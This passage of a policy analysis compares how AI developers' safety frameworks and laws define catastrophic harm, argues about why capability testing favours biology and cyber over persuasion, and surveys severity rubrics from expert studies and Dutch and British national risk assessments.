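| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2023) | Many people killed or severely harmed, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, four levels |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes; nuclear and radiological in the lower tier | Yes | Yes | No |
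| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Listed, but without tiers |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework (2026) | "Severe", with no figure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, one threshold |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | For its higher biological threshold, damage far beyond COVID-19 | Yes | Dropped in February 2026 | Yes | No |
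| xAI, risk management framework (2025) | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Significant impact on the EU market, with no minimum in deaths or euros | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, required |
| SB 53, California (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No |
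| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) | Red lines for intolerable risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an early warning level |
| US proposal (November 2026) | Hazard levels | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

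## Where testing effort goes, and whether the units explain it

A company can test for a risk that its framework leaves out, or list a risk without testing for it. The best public evidence of what developers test is the system card, a report they publish with a new model.

### Counting the tests

The count below includes a test only if it measures what a model can do and the developer reports a separate result for it. A test with several scenarios counts once. The count excludes tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfill it.

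By this rule, Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 has seven tests in biology and chemistry, four in cyber and one in persuasion. People work with the model in two of the biology tests. In one, experts and non-experts try to plan an attack, and in the other, biologists design a defence against an engineered crop disease. The other five biology and chemistry tests are automated. The cyber tests measure whether the model can find or exploit flaws in software, and the persuasion test simulates an influence campaign. An earlier Anthropic card had the same ratio of four cyber tests to one persuasion test. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, reports that Anthropic's November card again has one section on influence campaigns.

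Under the capabilities OpenAI tracks, its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has three groups of tests for biology and chemistry, two for cyber and none for persuasion. The biology material takes up 16 pages, and Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several tests that are only loosely connected to an attack. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses 21 unpublished experiments will support. Another measures the accuracy and novelty of the methods the model invents for computational biology. OpenAI justifies the second by saying that scientific creativity could lead to threats that are hard to anticipate. Since OpenAI accepts such an indirect connection in biology, it could accept one in persuasion too.

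Google is the exception. Its October report on Gemini 4 Argon gave manipulation more pages than weapons and cyber combined.

| System card | What the row counts | Biology or weapons | Cyber | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Capability tests | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Pages on those tests | 16 | 6 | About 2 |
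| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | Groups of tests | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Pages of assessment | About 5 | About 2 | About 11 |

The imbalance therefore exists at OpenAI and Anthropic but not at Google. Other developers also vary. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on weapons, cyber and harmful manipulation.

These counts treat a short quiz and an eight-week laboratory trial as equal. Counting participants instead gives the opposite result. The laboratory trial, the computer-based novice trial and Amazon's attack-planning trial had 737 participants in total, while Google DeepMind's manipulation study and the British experiments on political persuasion had 87,078. This comparison is also crude, because a laboratory participant took part for eight weeks and a survey participant for perhaps ten minutes, but it shows that research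 on AI persuasion is plentiful. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly lack persuasion testing tied to the release of a particular model. Google DeepMind (2026) tied its research to a release by using the methods from its study to test Gemini 3 Pro.

Evidence on how testing is divided across the whole industry is thinner. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. It found that the frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as weapons and cyber offence, and that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The study covers what companies promise rather than what they test, but it suggests that a domain missing from the original list is unlikely to be added later.

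Government testers have published similar priorities, though these priorities don't show how the testers divide their money. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as concerns. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as risks for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study.

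The British institute has still done a lot of work on persuasion. Its researchers led the experiments with 76,977 British adults, and it has a team that studies how AI influences people. Both governments put weapons and cyber near the top of their lists of priorities, but neither list contains a cutoff in deaths or dollars, so the preference for these domains doesn't depend on one.

### An inconclusive result

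Anthropic sets no threshold for persuasion in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it sets two in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for meeting legal duties in California and the EU. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half the steps needed to set up an influence campaign that would normally take several skilled operators. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

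To test for this, Anthropic puts the model in a simulation of several social media platforms and tells it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. The platforms ban accounts and limit how often the model can post. The model tries to lower turnout for a candidate in one scenario and to inflame divisions between groups in the other. Anthropic uses a version of the model with reduced safety training, so that refusals don't hide what it can do.

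Mythos 5.1 got median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 at the hardest level, compared with 23.5 and 26 for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Both scores were in the range for Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The scores were close to the maximum, so the test could no longer separate models near the threshold. Claude also played the campaign's targets, so the test can't measure whether real people would come to trust the model.

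Those are good reasons to doubt the result, but Anthropic handles doubt differently in biology. It isn't fully confident that Mythos 5.1 reaches its lower biological threshold, but it treats the model as though it does and adds safeguards. For persuasion, it concluded only that the model had not conclusively passed Tier 2.

Anthropic plans to drop a biology test in which a model designs DNA fragments to get past screening by companies that make DNA. The company doubts that a good score means the designs would work. Six other biology and chemistry tests would remain, but the card has only one capability test for persuasion, so dropping that one would leave none.

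### Do the units predict which documents cover persuasion?

If counting harm in deaths and dollars caused the imbalance, persuasion should be missing from documents that use those units and present in those that don't. The table applies this test to nine laws and policies. It leaves out Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which compares biological harm with COVID-19 instead of giving a figure.

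| Document | Counts harm in deaths or dollars? | Covers persuasion? | Fits the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2023) | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Yes | Listed, without tiers | No |
| xAI, risk management framework (2025) | Yes | No | Yes |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Yes | No | Yes |
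| Google, Frontier Safety Framework, versions 1 and 2 | No | No | No |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) | No | Yes | Yes |

Six of the nine documents fit the explanation, which is weak support for it. Five cover persuasion. If those five were spread at random among the nine, then about 36% of the time at least three would be among the four that don't use deaths or dollars. The documents also influenced each other, so they provide less evidence than nine independent cases would.

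The changes within OpenAI and Google are more informative, because most other things about each company stayed the same. OpenAI used almost the same units in 2023 and 2025, but covered persuasion only in 2023. Google never used a figure, but began covering persuasion only in its third version. Something other than the units must have caused both changes in coverage.

The European and Chinese frameworks partly support the units explanation. One developer's framework, reproduced by METR (2025), defines systemic risk as large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, which covers a stolen election without converting it into money. But the same framework also lists harmful manipulation as one of its four main risks, as the EU's Code requires. Because the broader definition and the explicit list were introduced together, nobody can tell from this case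 which of them led developers to cover persuasion.

Drafters could also have chosen units to suit the domains they already had in mind. SB 1047's separate measures for weapons and cyberattacks make most sense if its drafters began with those two domains and then looked for a way to measure harm in each.

Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and found that thresholds often depend on words like "severe" without any measurable condition. This is another difficulty for the units explanation, because a precise cutoff can't have determined what most of these companies test if they don't have one. Staff who read "severe" may plausibly still picture a pandemic rather than a corrupted election. But then the cause is what people imagine when they think of a catastrophe, and changing the number or unit in a law might do little to change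 that.

### Legal duties

The timing suggests that an explicit list of required risks matters more than the units. The EU published its Code of Practice in July 2025. Google added its manipulation threshold that September, and xAI's card had a manipulation section by April 2026. Anthropic introduced its influence-campaign test that same April, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*. California adopted its cutoffs in deaths and dollars during the same period, so persuasion testing grew at these three companies while those units became more established in law.

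The Code can't fully explain where testing effort goes. OpenAI tested persuasion before the Code existed, and although it has since signed the Code, its newest system card doesn't list persuasion among the tracked capabilities. The company may test persuasion elsewhere and report the results only to regulators.

A company's own list of risks seems to affect testing less than the law's list does. Anthropic removed cyber from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, but still ran four cyber tests on Mythos 5.1. The reason may be partly commercial. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a product that uses the model to find flaws in software, and in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) it invites organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply for a version with fewer restrictions. A developer can advertise a high score for finding software flaws or predicting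 how proteins behave, but would be unlikely to advertise one for manipulating voters.

### Automation and the cost of participants

Cyber tests are easy to automate because a program can check whether an attack worked. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists 79 cyber challenges that Google had used or developed by July 2025, including a suite it had released for others to use. Once someone has written a challenge, running it on the next model takes little effort.

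This explains why developers run more cyber tests than persuasion tests, but not why they run so many in biology, where automated scores are much less reliable. Anthropic, for example, has doubts about its DNA test. Biology tests also take a lot of human effort. In an exercise for Anthropic's November card, 16 people worked on each of two scenarios and had 16 hours to complete the task. Mowshowitz reports that 13 said they needed the model to finish a task about viruses that infect bacteria, and 14 said the same of a task about rare earths.

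Persuasion experiments need many more people, but the people don't need expertise. The usual formula for the number of participants in each group is:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ attitude shift)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 80%. Suppose answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points and each participant costs $2.39, Chen and colleagues' estimate for reaching someone through the survey site Prolific.

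| Attitude shift to detect | People needed in total | Approximate recruitment cost |
|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 350 | $840 |
| 3 points | 3,136 | $7,500 |
| 1 point | 28,224 | $67,000 |

Staff time and longer conversations would add to this cost, but the largest figure is still a small fraction of the $1.9 million that METR estimated for the biggest laboratory trial in biology. Current models shift opinions by about 13 points, so a basic check before release would need only a few hundred people, though telling two similar models apart would take thousands.

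Cost is therefore a poor reason not to run a simple persuasion test. There is a better, ethical reason for not testing the worst cases. To test on real people whether a model meets Anthropic's Tier 2, researchers would have to manipulate them for weeks without their knowledge, and few ethics boards would allow that, whatever the budget.

### Politics, expertise and remedies

Testing political persuasion can get an evaluator accused of policing speech, and there is good evidence that this risk affects governments. Besides the British promise about freedom of speech, the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation from the risk management guidance of NIST, the agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Civil servants there would have a reason to prefer testing for pathogens over testing for persuasion.

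Companies seem less deterred by politics. Anthropic tests whether Claude treats opposing political views fairly, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and publishes the results. Google tests manipulation in finance, health and elections, and both of Anthropic's influence scenarios are political. If politics were the main obstacle, developers would test manipulation in finance or health and avoid elections.

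Existing expertise is a more convincing explanation. Governments have had specialists in biological defence and computer security for decades, and developers can hire them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example of how quickly specialists can test a model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that already had the benchmarks it needed, got access to OpenAI's model on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on November 13, before the public release on November 17. Academics have comparable skill in measuring persuasion, but their studies often take months or years to appear, and election authorities don't usually test AI models.

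Expertise can't be the whole explanation, though. Some governments have agencies for foreign disinformation, such as Viginum in France and the Psychological Defence Agency in Sweden. In April 2025, the US government closed the State Department office that did this work. So the US lacks an agency to lead on persuasion partly because of the political controversy, and the explanations based on expertise and controversy overlap.

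SecureBio's report also shows how a developer can act on a biology result. It found that an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening when OpenAI's separate biology filters were off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. A persuasion result is harder to act on, because the same skill helps people write propaganda, charity appeals and job applications. Anthropic can reserve some biology and cyber abilities for vetted customers, but it would lose much of its ordinary business if it did the same for persuasive writing.

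Developers can still reduce the risk from persuasion. In the experiments with debaters, limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies removed its advantage over the coached debaters. Models can also refuse clear abuse. Without a system prompt, Anthropic's model responded harmlessly to 99.67% of 300 prompts that broke its election rules, although it gave an appropriate response in only 90% of longer test conversations. A developer can train a model to refuse to script a fake phone call about polling places without knowing how many voters the call would have fooled, which may explain why companies study how models respond to political requests more than how persuasive they are.

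The effects of persuasion may also be too small to justify much testing, since most known influence operations have reached few people. The same reasoning would count against testing biology. The worst biological attacks in US history killed five people, and Amazon found no material uplift for non-experts in planning an attack. Developers test biology heavily because of the harm it could cause, so they would need another reason to judge persuasion only by its past effects.

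### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations predict more tests in biology and cyber than in persuasion, so that pattern alone can't show which is right. The last column of the table lists observations that would help distinguish between them.

| Explanation | Accounts for biology's lead? | Accounts for cyber's lead? | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of harm | Yes | Yes | A developer changes only its definition of harm, and its testing changes too |
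| Lists of risks in law | Partly | Partly | Manipulation testing falls after the EU removes it from the required risks |
| Commercial value | Partly | Yes | Developers cut biology and cyber tests that no longer help to sell a model |
| Automation | No | Yes | Persuasion tests multiply once simulated people respond like real ones |
| Cost of participants | No | Yes | Persuasion tests multiply once recruitment gets cheaper, without better simulations |
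| Political controversy | Yes, for governments | Yes, for governments | Testers study financial manipulation but avoid elections |
| Existing expertise | Yes | Yes | Countries with disinformation agencies test persuasion more |
| Few remedies | Yes | Yes | Testing increases after someone develops a safeguard that works |
| Small effects | Doubtful | Yes | Testing increases after a field study finds a large effect |

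On present evidence, existing expertise best explains biology's lead in testing, and ease of automation best explains cyber's. The inclusion of manipulation in legal lists seems to explain much of the recent growth in manipulation testing. Counting harm in deaths and dollars probably has more influence on laws such as SB 53, where these units determine what a developer must assess, than on the tests that developers run voluntarily. Even if SB 53 used different units, its list of covered conduct would still exclude most persuasion.

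OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework could better test whether the units explain where testing effort goes. If the company keeps deaths and dollars but restores persuasion, the units were not the obstacle. If it adds a measure of political harm and then starts testing persuasion, the units become a more plausible explanation, provided that no new law required the tests. It would also help if OpenAI published its reasons for including or rejecting each category, which it did not do for persuasion in 2025.

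## Scales that rate political harm beside deaths and dollars

If OpenAI added a measure of political harm to its framework, it could draw on the severity rubrics that researchers and governments already use. These tables describe each level of seriousness separately for several kinds of harm. The fourth level, for example, might stand for a certain number of deaths, a certain sum of money or the breakdown of a country's institutions. Evaluators can then rate a stolen election without putting a money value on democracy.

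### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric of this kind to compare 24 AI risks. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

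The experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163 per risk. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the next five years to be. They did this once for a world that adds no new safeguards against AI risks and once for a world that makes practical, cost-effective efforts. These five risks had the highest average severity without new safeguards:

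| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

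When the scale included political harm, experts rated power centralization about as severe as weapons and cyberattacks. The study's category is a little broader than power concentration because it also covers an unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

The false information category covers AI systems that mislead people inadvertently, such as a chatbot that gives a wrong answer. Influence operations belong to a separate category, "disinformation & influence", which did not reach the top five. Persuasion is also one of the abilities that make up "dangerous capabilities", so no single score in the study measures the risk from AI persuasion.

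The researchers also asked every expert to name the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). This question did not use the rubric's levels, which suggests that the experts' concern about political harm didn't depend on the rubric having a column for it.

One of the study's 24 risks, harm to AI systems themselves, fit none of the rubric's ten kinds of harm. The researchers told experts to adapt the column on human rights, which many found difficult. Experts gave the risk low ratings, but the researchers warn against reading these as a judgement that it is unimportant. The lack of a suitable column may have lowered the ratings, though experts may also have had other reasons. The same warning would apply to a political harm rated on a scale of deaths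 and dollars.

The percentages are probably too high. Experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years, even with practical safeguards. Saeri and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AI risks rather than for a record of accurate forecasts, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Comparing the risks is more useful if the bias is similar for each, but it may not be, since the researchers think some experts found it easier to picture a security disaster than a gradual social change.

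### Matching the columns

Saeri and colleagues adapted their rubric from two existing scales. Three of its ten columns are enough to show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities, limited misinformation |
| Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
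| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, undermining of institutions |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

A cyberattack that costs $5 billion is Severe on this scale, and so is an attack that kills 500,000 people. At the $8 million per death that Righetti used for an engineered epidemic, those deaths would come to $4 trillion, 800 times the cost of the cyberattack. The Jaguar Land Rover hack, which cost about $2.5 billion, would also be rated Severe.

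The mismatch grows as the harm gets larger. The Severe level starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which implies $1 million per death. The Catastrophic level starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which implies only $100,000 per death. Although nobody chose this, anyone who compares a biological risk with a cyber risk on this scale values each life less in larger disasters.

The political column is harder to check because it contains no numbers. "Election interference" is rated Minor, the same as a loss of at most $1 million, while "Authoritarian takeover" is rated Severe. In the earlier invented example, a manipulated election led to $800 billion in lost income, which is Catastrophic in the financial column. An expert could therefore rate one manipulated election Minor, Severe or Catastrophic, depending on which column they use and how far ahead they trace the consequences.

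The researchers acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever column was easiest to quantify, or imagined different routes to the same level. One expert could have called power centralization catastrophic because of a permanent dictatorship, and another because workers would lose more than $100 billion. The 18% figure combines both judgements, so it doesn't show that experts consider a lost democracy as bad as a million deaths.

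In a pilot with six experts, the Catastrophic level in the dollar column began at $10 billion, but some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The researchers raised that threshold to $100 billion and left the level below unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion now fits neither level. Their reason for the change suggests they were thinking of yearly totals rather than single incidents. If so, the $67.9 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues expected one AI model to add to cybercrime would reach the Catastrophic level within two years, even if no single attack came close.

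The average scores add another distortion because they treat the five levels as equally far apart. An expert who is certain of Substantial harm gives an average score of 3, and so does one who sees a 50% chance of Negligible harm and a 50% chance of Catastrophic harm. But the first expects fewer than 100 deaths, while the second expects at least 500,000 on average.

People who add a column for political harm therefore no longer have to count the harm, but they do have to decide how its levels compare with those of other harms. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on the levels. This would make the comparison explicit, but experts would still have to decide how many deaths are as bad as the end of a democracy, which no experiment can determine. A definition that counts only deaths and dollars leaves political harm at zero, so a rubric that puts a stolen election on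 the wrong level is at least something critics can correct.

### How governments score political disruption

Governments were comparing unlike disasters long before AI researchers were. In the *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022*, a group of Dutch research institutes and intelligence services called the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts rates more than 60 scenarios, from floods to foreign subversion. Experts judge how likely each scenario is within five years and rate its impact on 18 criteria, each with five classes. The Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) confirms that the assessment is still part of the framework for the whole government.

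The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's Dutch-language manual, *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), sets out the scoring rules. To score harm to democracy, experts decide whether the harm to each of five elements is absent, limited or considerable: political representation, public administration, public order and security, the independent judiciary, and constitutional rights and freedoms. The class depends on how many elements are harmed and how badly.

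| Class | Deaths | Costs | Example of harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Under 10 | Under €50 million | Limited harm to one or two elements |
| Substantial | 10 to 100 | €50 million to €500 million | Limited harm to three or four elements |
| Serious | 100 to 1,000 | €500 million to €5 billion | Considerable harm to one element |
| Very serious | 1,000 to 10,000 | €5 billion to €50 billion | Harm to three elements, considerable for at least two |
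| Catastrophic | Over 10,000 | Over €50 billion | Harm to all five elements, considerable for at least three |

The manual defines "considerable" harm for each element. Harm to political representation, for example, is considerable if it affects a large share of politicians or if people stop voting in large numbers. If the harm to every affected element is limited but lasts more than six months, the score rises by one class.

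This scale equates deaths with money much more consistently than the experts' rubric does, because every boundary between its classes implies the same €5 million per death. Its costs include lost income as well as repairs, so it would count a factory shutdown that might not count as property damage in California.

The scale also avoids a perverse result of casualty cutoffs, which rank a failed coup that kills many people above a successful one that kills nobody. Suppose the Dutch army took power without killing anyone and suspended most of the constitution, as Thailand's army did in 2014. The coup would be rated at least Very serious, because it would do considerable harm to at least political representation, public administration and constitutional rights. A failed coup with 240 deaths, like Turkey's in 2016, would be rated only Serious based on its death toll.

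Two more criteria cover social disruption. For daily life, experts estimate how many people can't work, study, shop or otherwise take part in society, and for how long. For the social climate, they consider people's emotions, their behaviour and the consequences for society, on a scale from public indignation to hostile groups and a series of killings. If emotions and behaviour fall into different classes, experts use the class for behaviour. Unrest with no lasting effect gets the lowest class or no score, so a brief panic over a fake video would count for little or nothing.

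In one scenario, Russia uses the Dutch debate about migration to divide society. The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts rated the scenario's overall impact Serious and put its likelihood in the highest class, at least 50% within five years. It rated the impact of a terrorist attack with a biological weapon one class lower, Substantial, and that of a new pandemic like COVID-19 Catastrophic.

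The political criteria thus allowed an influence operation to rank above a biological attack, which would be very unlikely on a scale of deaths. But the Russian scenario is a "hybrid" operation, meaning hostile acts short of armed conflict that can combine disinformation with cyberattacks and other methods, so its score doesn't measure persuasion alone. The experts also met in early 2022, before current AI models existed.

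A bigger weakness, which the network itself identifies, is that a single scenario can't capture hybrid threats, because they consist of many small acts whose effects build up over years. The network describes these slow threats in words and doesn't score them. A slow loss of trust in elections could therefore fall outside the Dutch scale for much the same reason that it falls outside California's single-incident clause.

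Britain's National Risk Register similarly rates impact on five levels, taking account of deaths, economic costs, disruption to essential services and public outrage. Vlek (2013), in *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?*, used decision theory to evaluate both countries' assessments when governments were increasingly adopting the method.

### Why multiplying the scores goes wrong

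A developer that borrowed these scales might number the classes from 1 to 5 and multiply likelihood by impact to get one score per risk. Many organisations do this, but it can put risks in the wrong order because class numbers are ordinal, meaning they show which class is higher but not by how much.

The error is easy to see in the Dutch classes, where "unlikely" (class 2) means a chance of 0.05% to 0.5% over five years and "somewhat likely" (class 3) means 0.5% to 5%.

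| Invented scenario | Likelihood class | Impact class | Product | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% chance of 150 deaths | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.4% chance of 9,000 deaths | 2 | 4 | 8 | 36 |

The scenario with the lower score has 40 times as many expected deaths. Adding the class numbers would be a little better, since most classes are about ten times as large as the one below, but both scenarios would still score 6.

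An evaluator can avoid the error for deaths and costs by going back to the original numbers, but not for harm to democracy, because those classes aren't based on numbers. The top class is also a problem for biological risks, because an attack that kills 11,000 people and a pandemic that kills five million both score 5.

### Thresholds in each domain's own units

Another remedy is to stop comparing domains and give each a threshold in units that suit it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) takes roughly this approach. It defines intolerable risks to include severe harm to public safety and human rights, economic loss, and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". Its eight risk categories include persuasion and manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

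Their first draft, from November 2024, covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities. After workshops with outside experts, they added slower harms, such as large-scale discrimination. They argue that a narrow focus on the misuse of advanced capabilities leaves out long-term effects such as the deterioration of democratic norms.

The paper recommends that developers measure each increase in risk against a suitable base case, leave a margin of safety for uncertainty, and add qualitative judgements where numbers are weak. It favours "good, not perfect" thresholds that companies can adopt before the harm occurs. For persuasion, the base case could be a professional canvasser. Canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points in the experiment with paid persuaders, so a developer might set the threshold at seven points and a warning level at five.

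The main objection is that such a threshold can lose its connection to harm. Leading models already move opinion by about 13 points, so they would all have exceeded this one, yet nobody has shown that they can swing an election. A developer could reasonably raise the threshold, but the unit provides no basis for deciding how far. With separate units, the developer also can't tell whether the persuasion threshold is stricter than the biological one. Raman and colleagues leave such choices to deliberation among companies, governments and others, and don't propose a standard severity scale.

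### A reserved minimum for each domain

A regulator could instead require developers to devote a minimum share of their testing to each domain. This would not require agreement on how bad a stolen election is, and it would prevent developers from dropping a domain because its harms are hard to measure. It would also produce evidence about persuasion that legislators currently lack.

A minimum testing requirement rewards developers for running tests, whether or not the tests are informative. If the rule required one test per domain, Anthropic's simulated influence campaign would satisfy it, even though the result was inconclusive. Requiring an informative test would be better, but the most informative tests of long-term manipulation would be unethical.

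Someone must also choose the domains. If each of Raman and colleagues' eight categories received a tenth of the budget, only a fifth would remain for developers to spend where they saw the most danger. A small minimum for each domain, such as one test that still distinguishes between current models, would take less away from work on biology and cyber than a fixed share of the budget would.

### Testing where a result would change a decision

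Decision theorists value information by what people would do differently if they had it. Applied to AI, the value of a test is roughly:

Value of a test = chance that the result changes a decision × harm avoided by the change − cost of the test

Suppose a developer already plans to apply its strongest biological safeguards to a new model, and another biology test has only a 2% chance of changing that plan. The developer is undecided about limits on political persuasion, and a persuasion test has a 30% chance of changing its decision. If the tests cost the same, the persuasion test is worth more as long as it could avoid more than a fifteenth of the harm the biology test could avoid.

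This rule still requires the developer to compare unlike harms, but the comparison is easier than the one a rubric requires. The developer only has to decide whether the political harm exceeds a fifteenth of the biological harm, not how many deaths equal a stolen election. Many people who would refuse to name an exact ratio could make that judgment.

The most serious objection is that the rule favours domains where developers already know how to act. If a company has no persuasion threshold and no safeguard it is willing to use, no test result will change its decision, so testing has no value under the rule and the company has a respectable argument for continuing to neglect persuasion. The company would also supply its own estimates of how likely a result is to change its decision, which outsiders could hardly check. A regulator could reduce both problems by making developers state, before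 each test, what they would do at each possible result.
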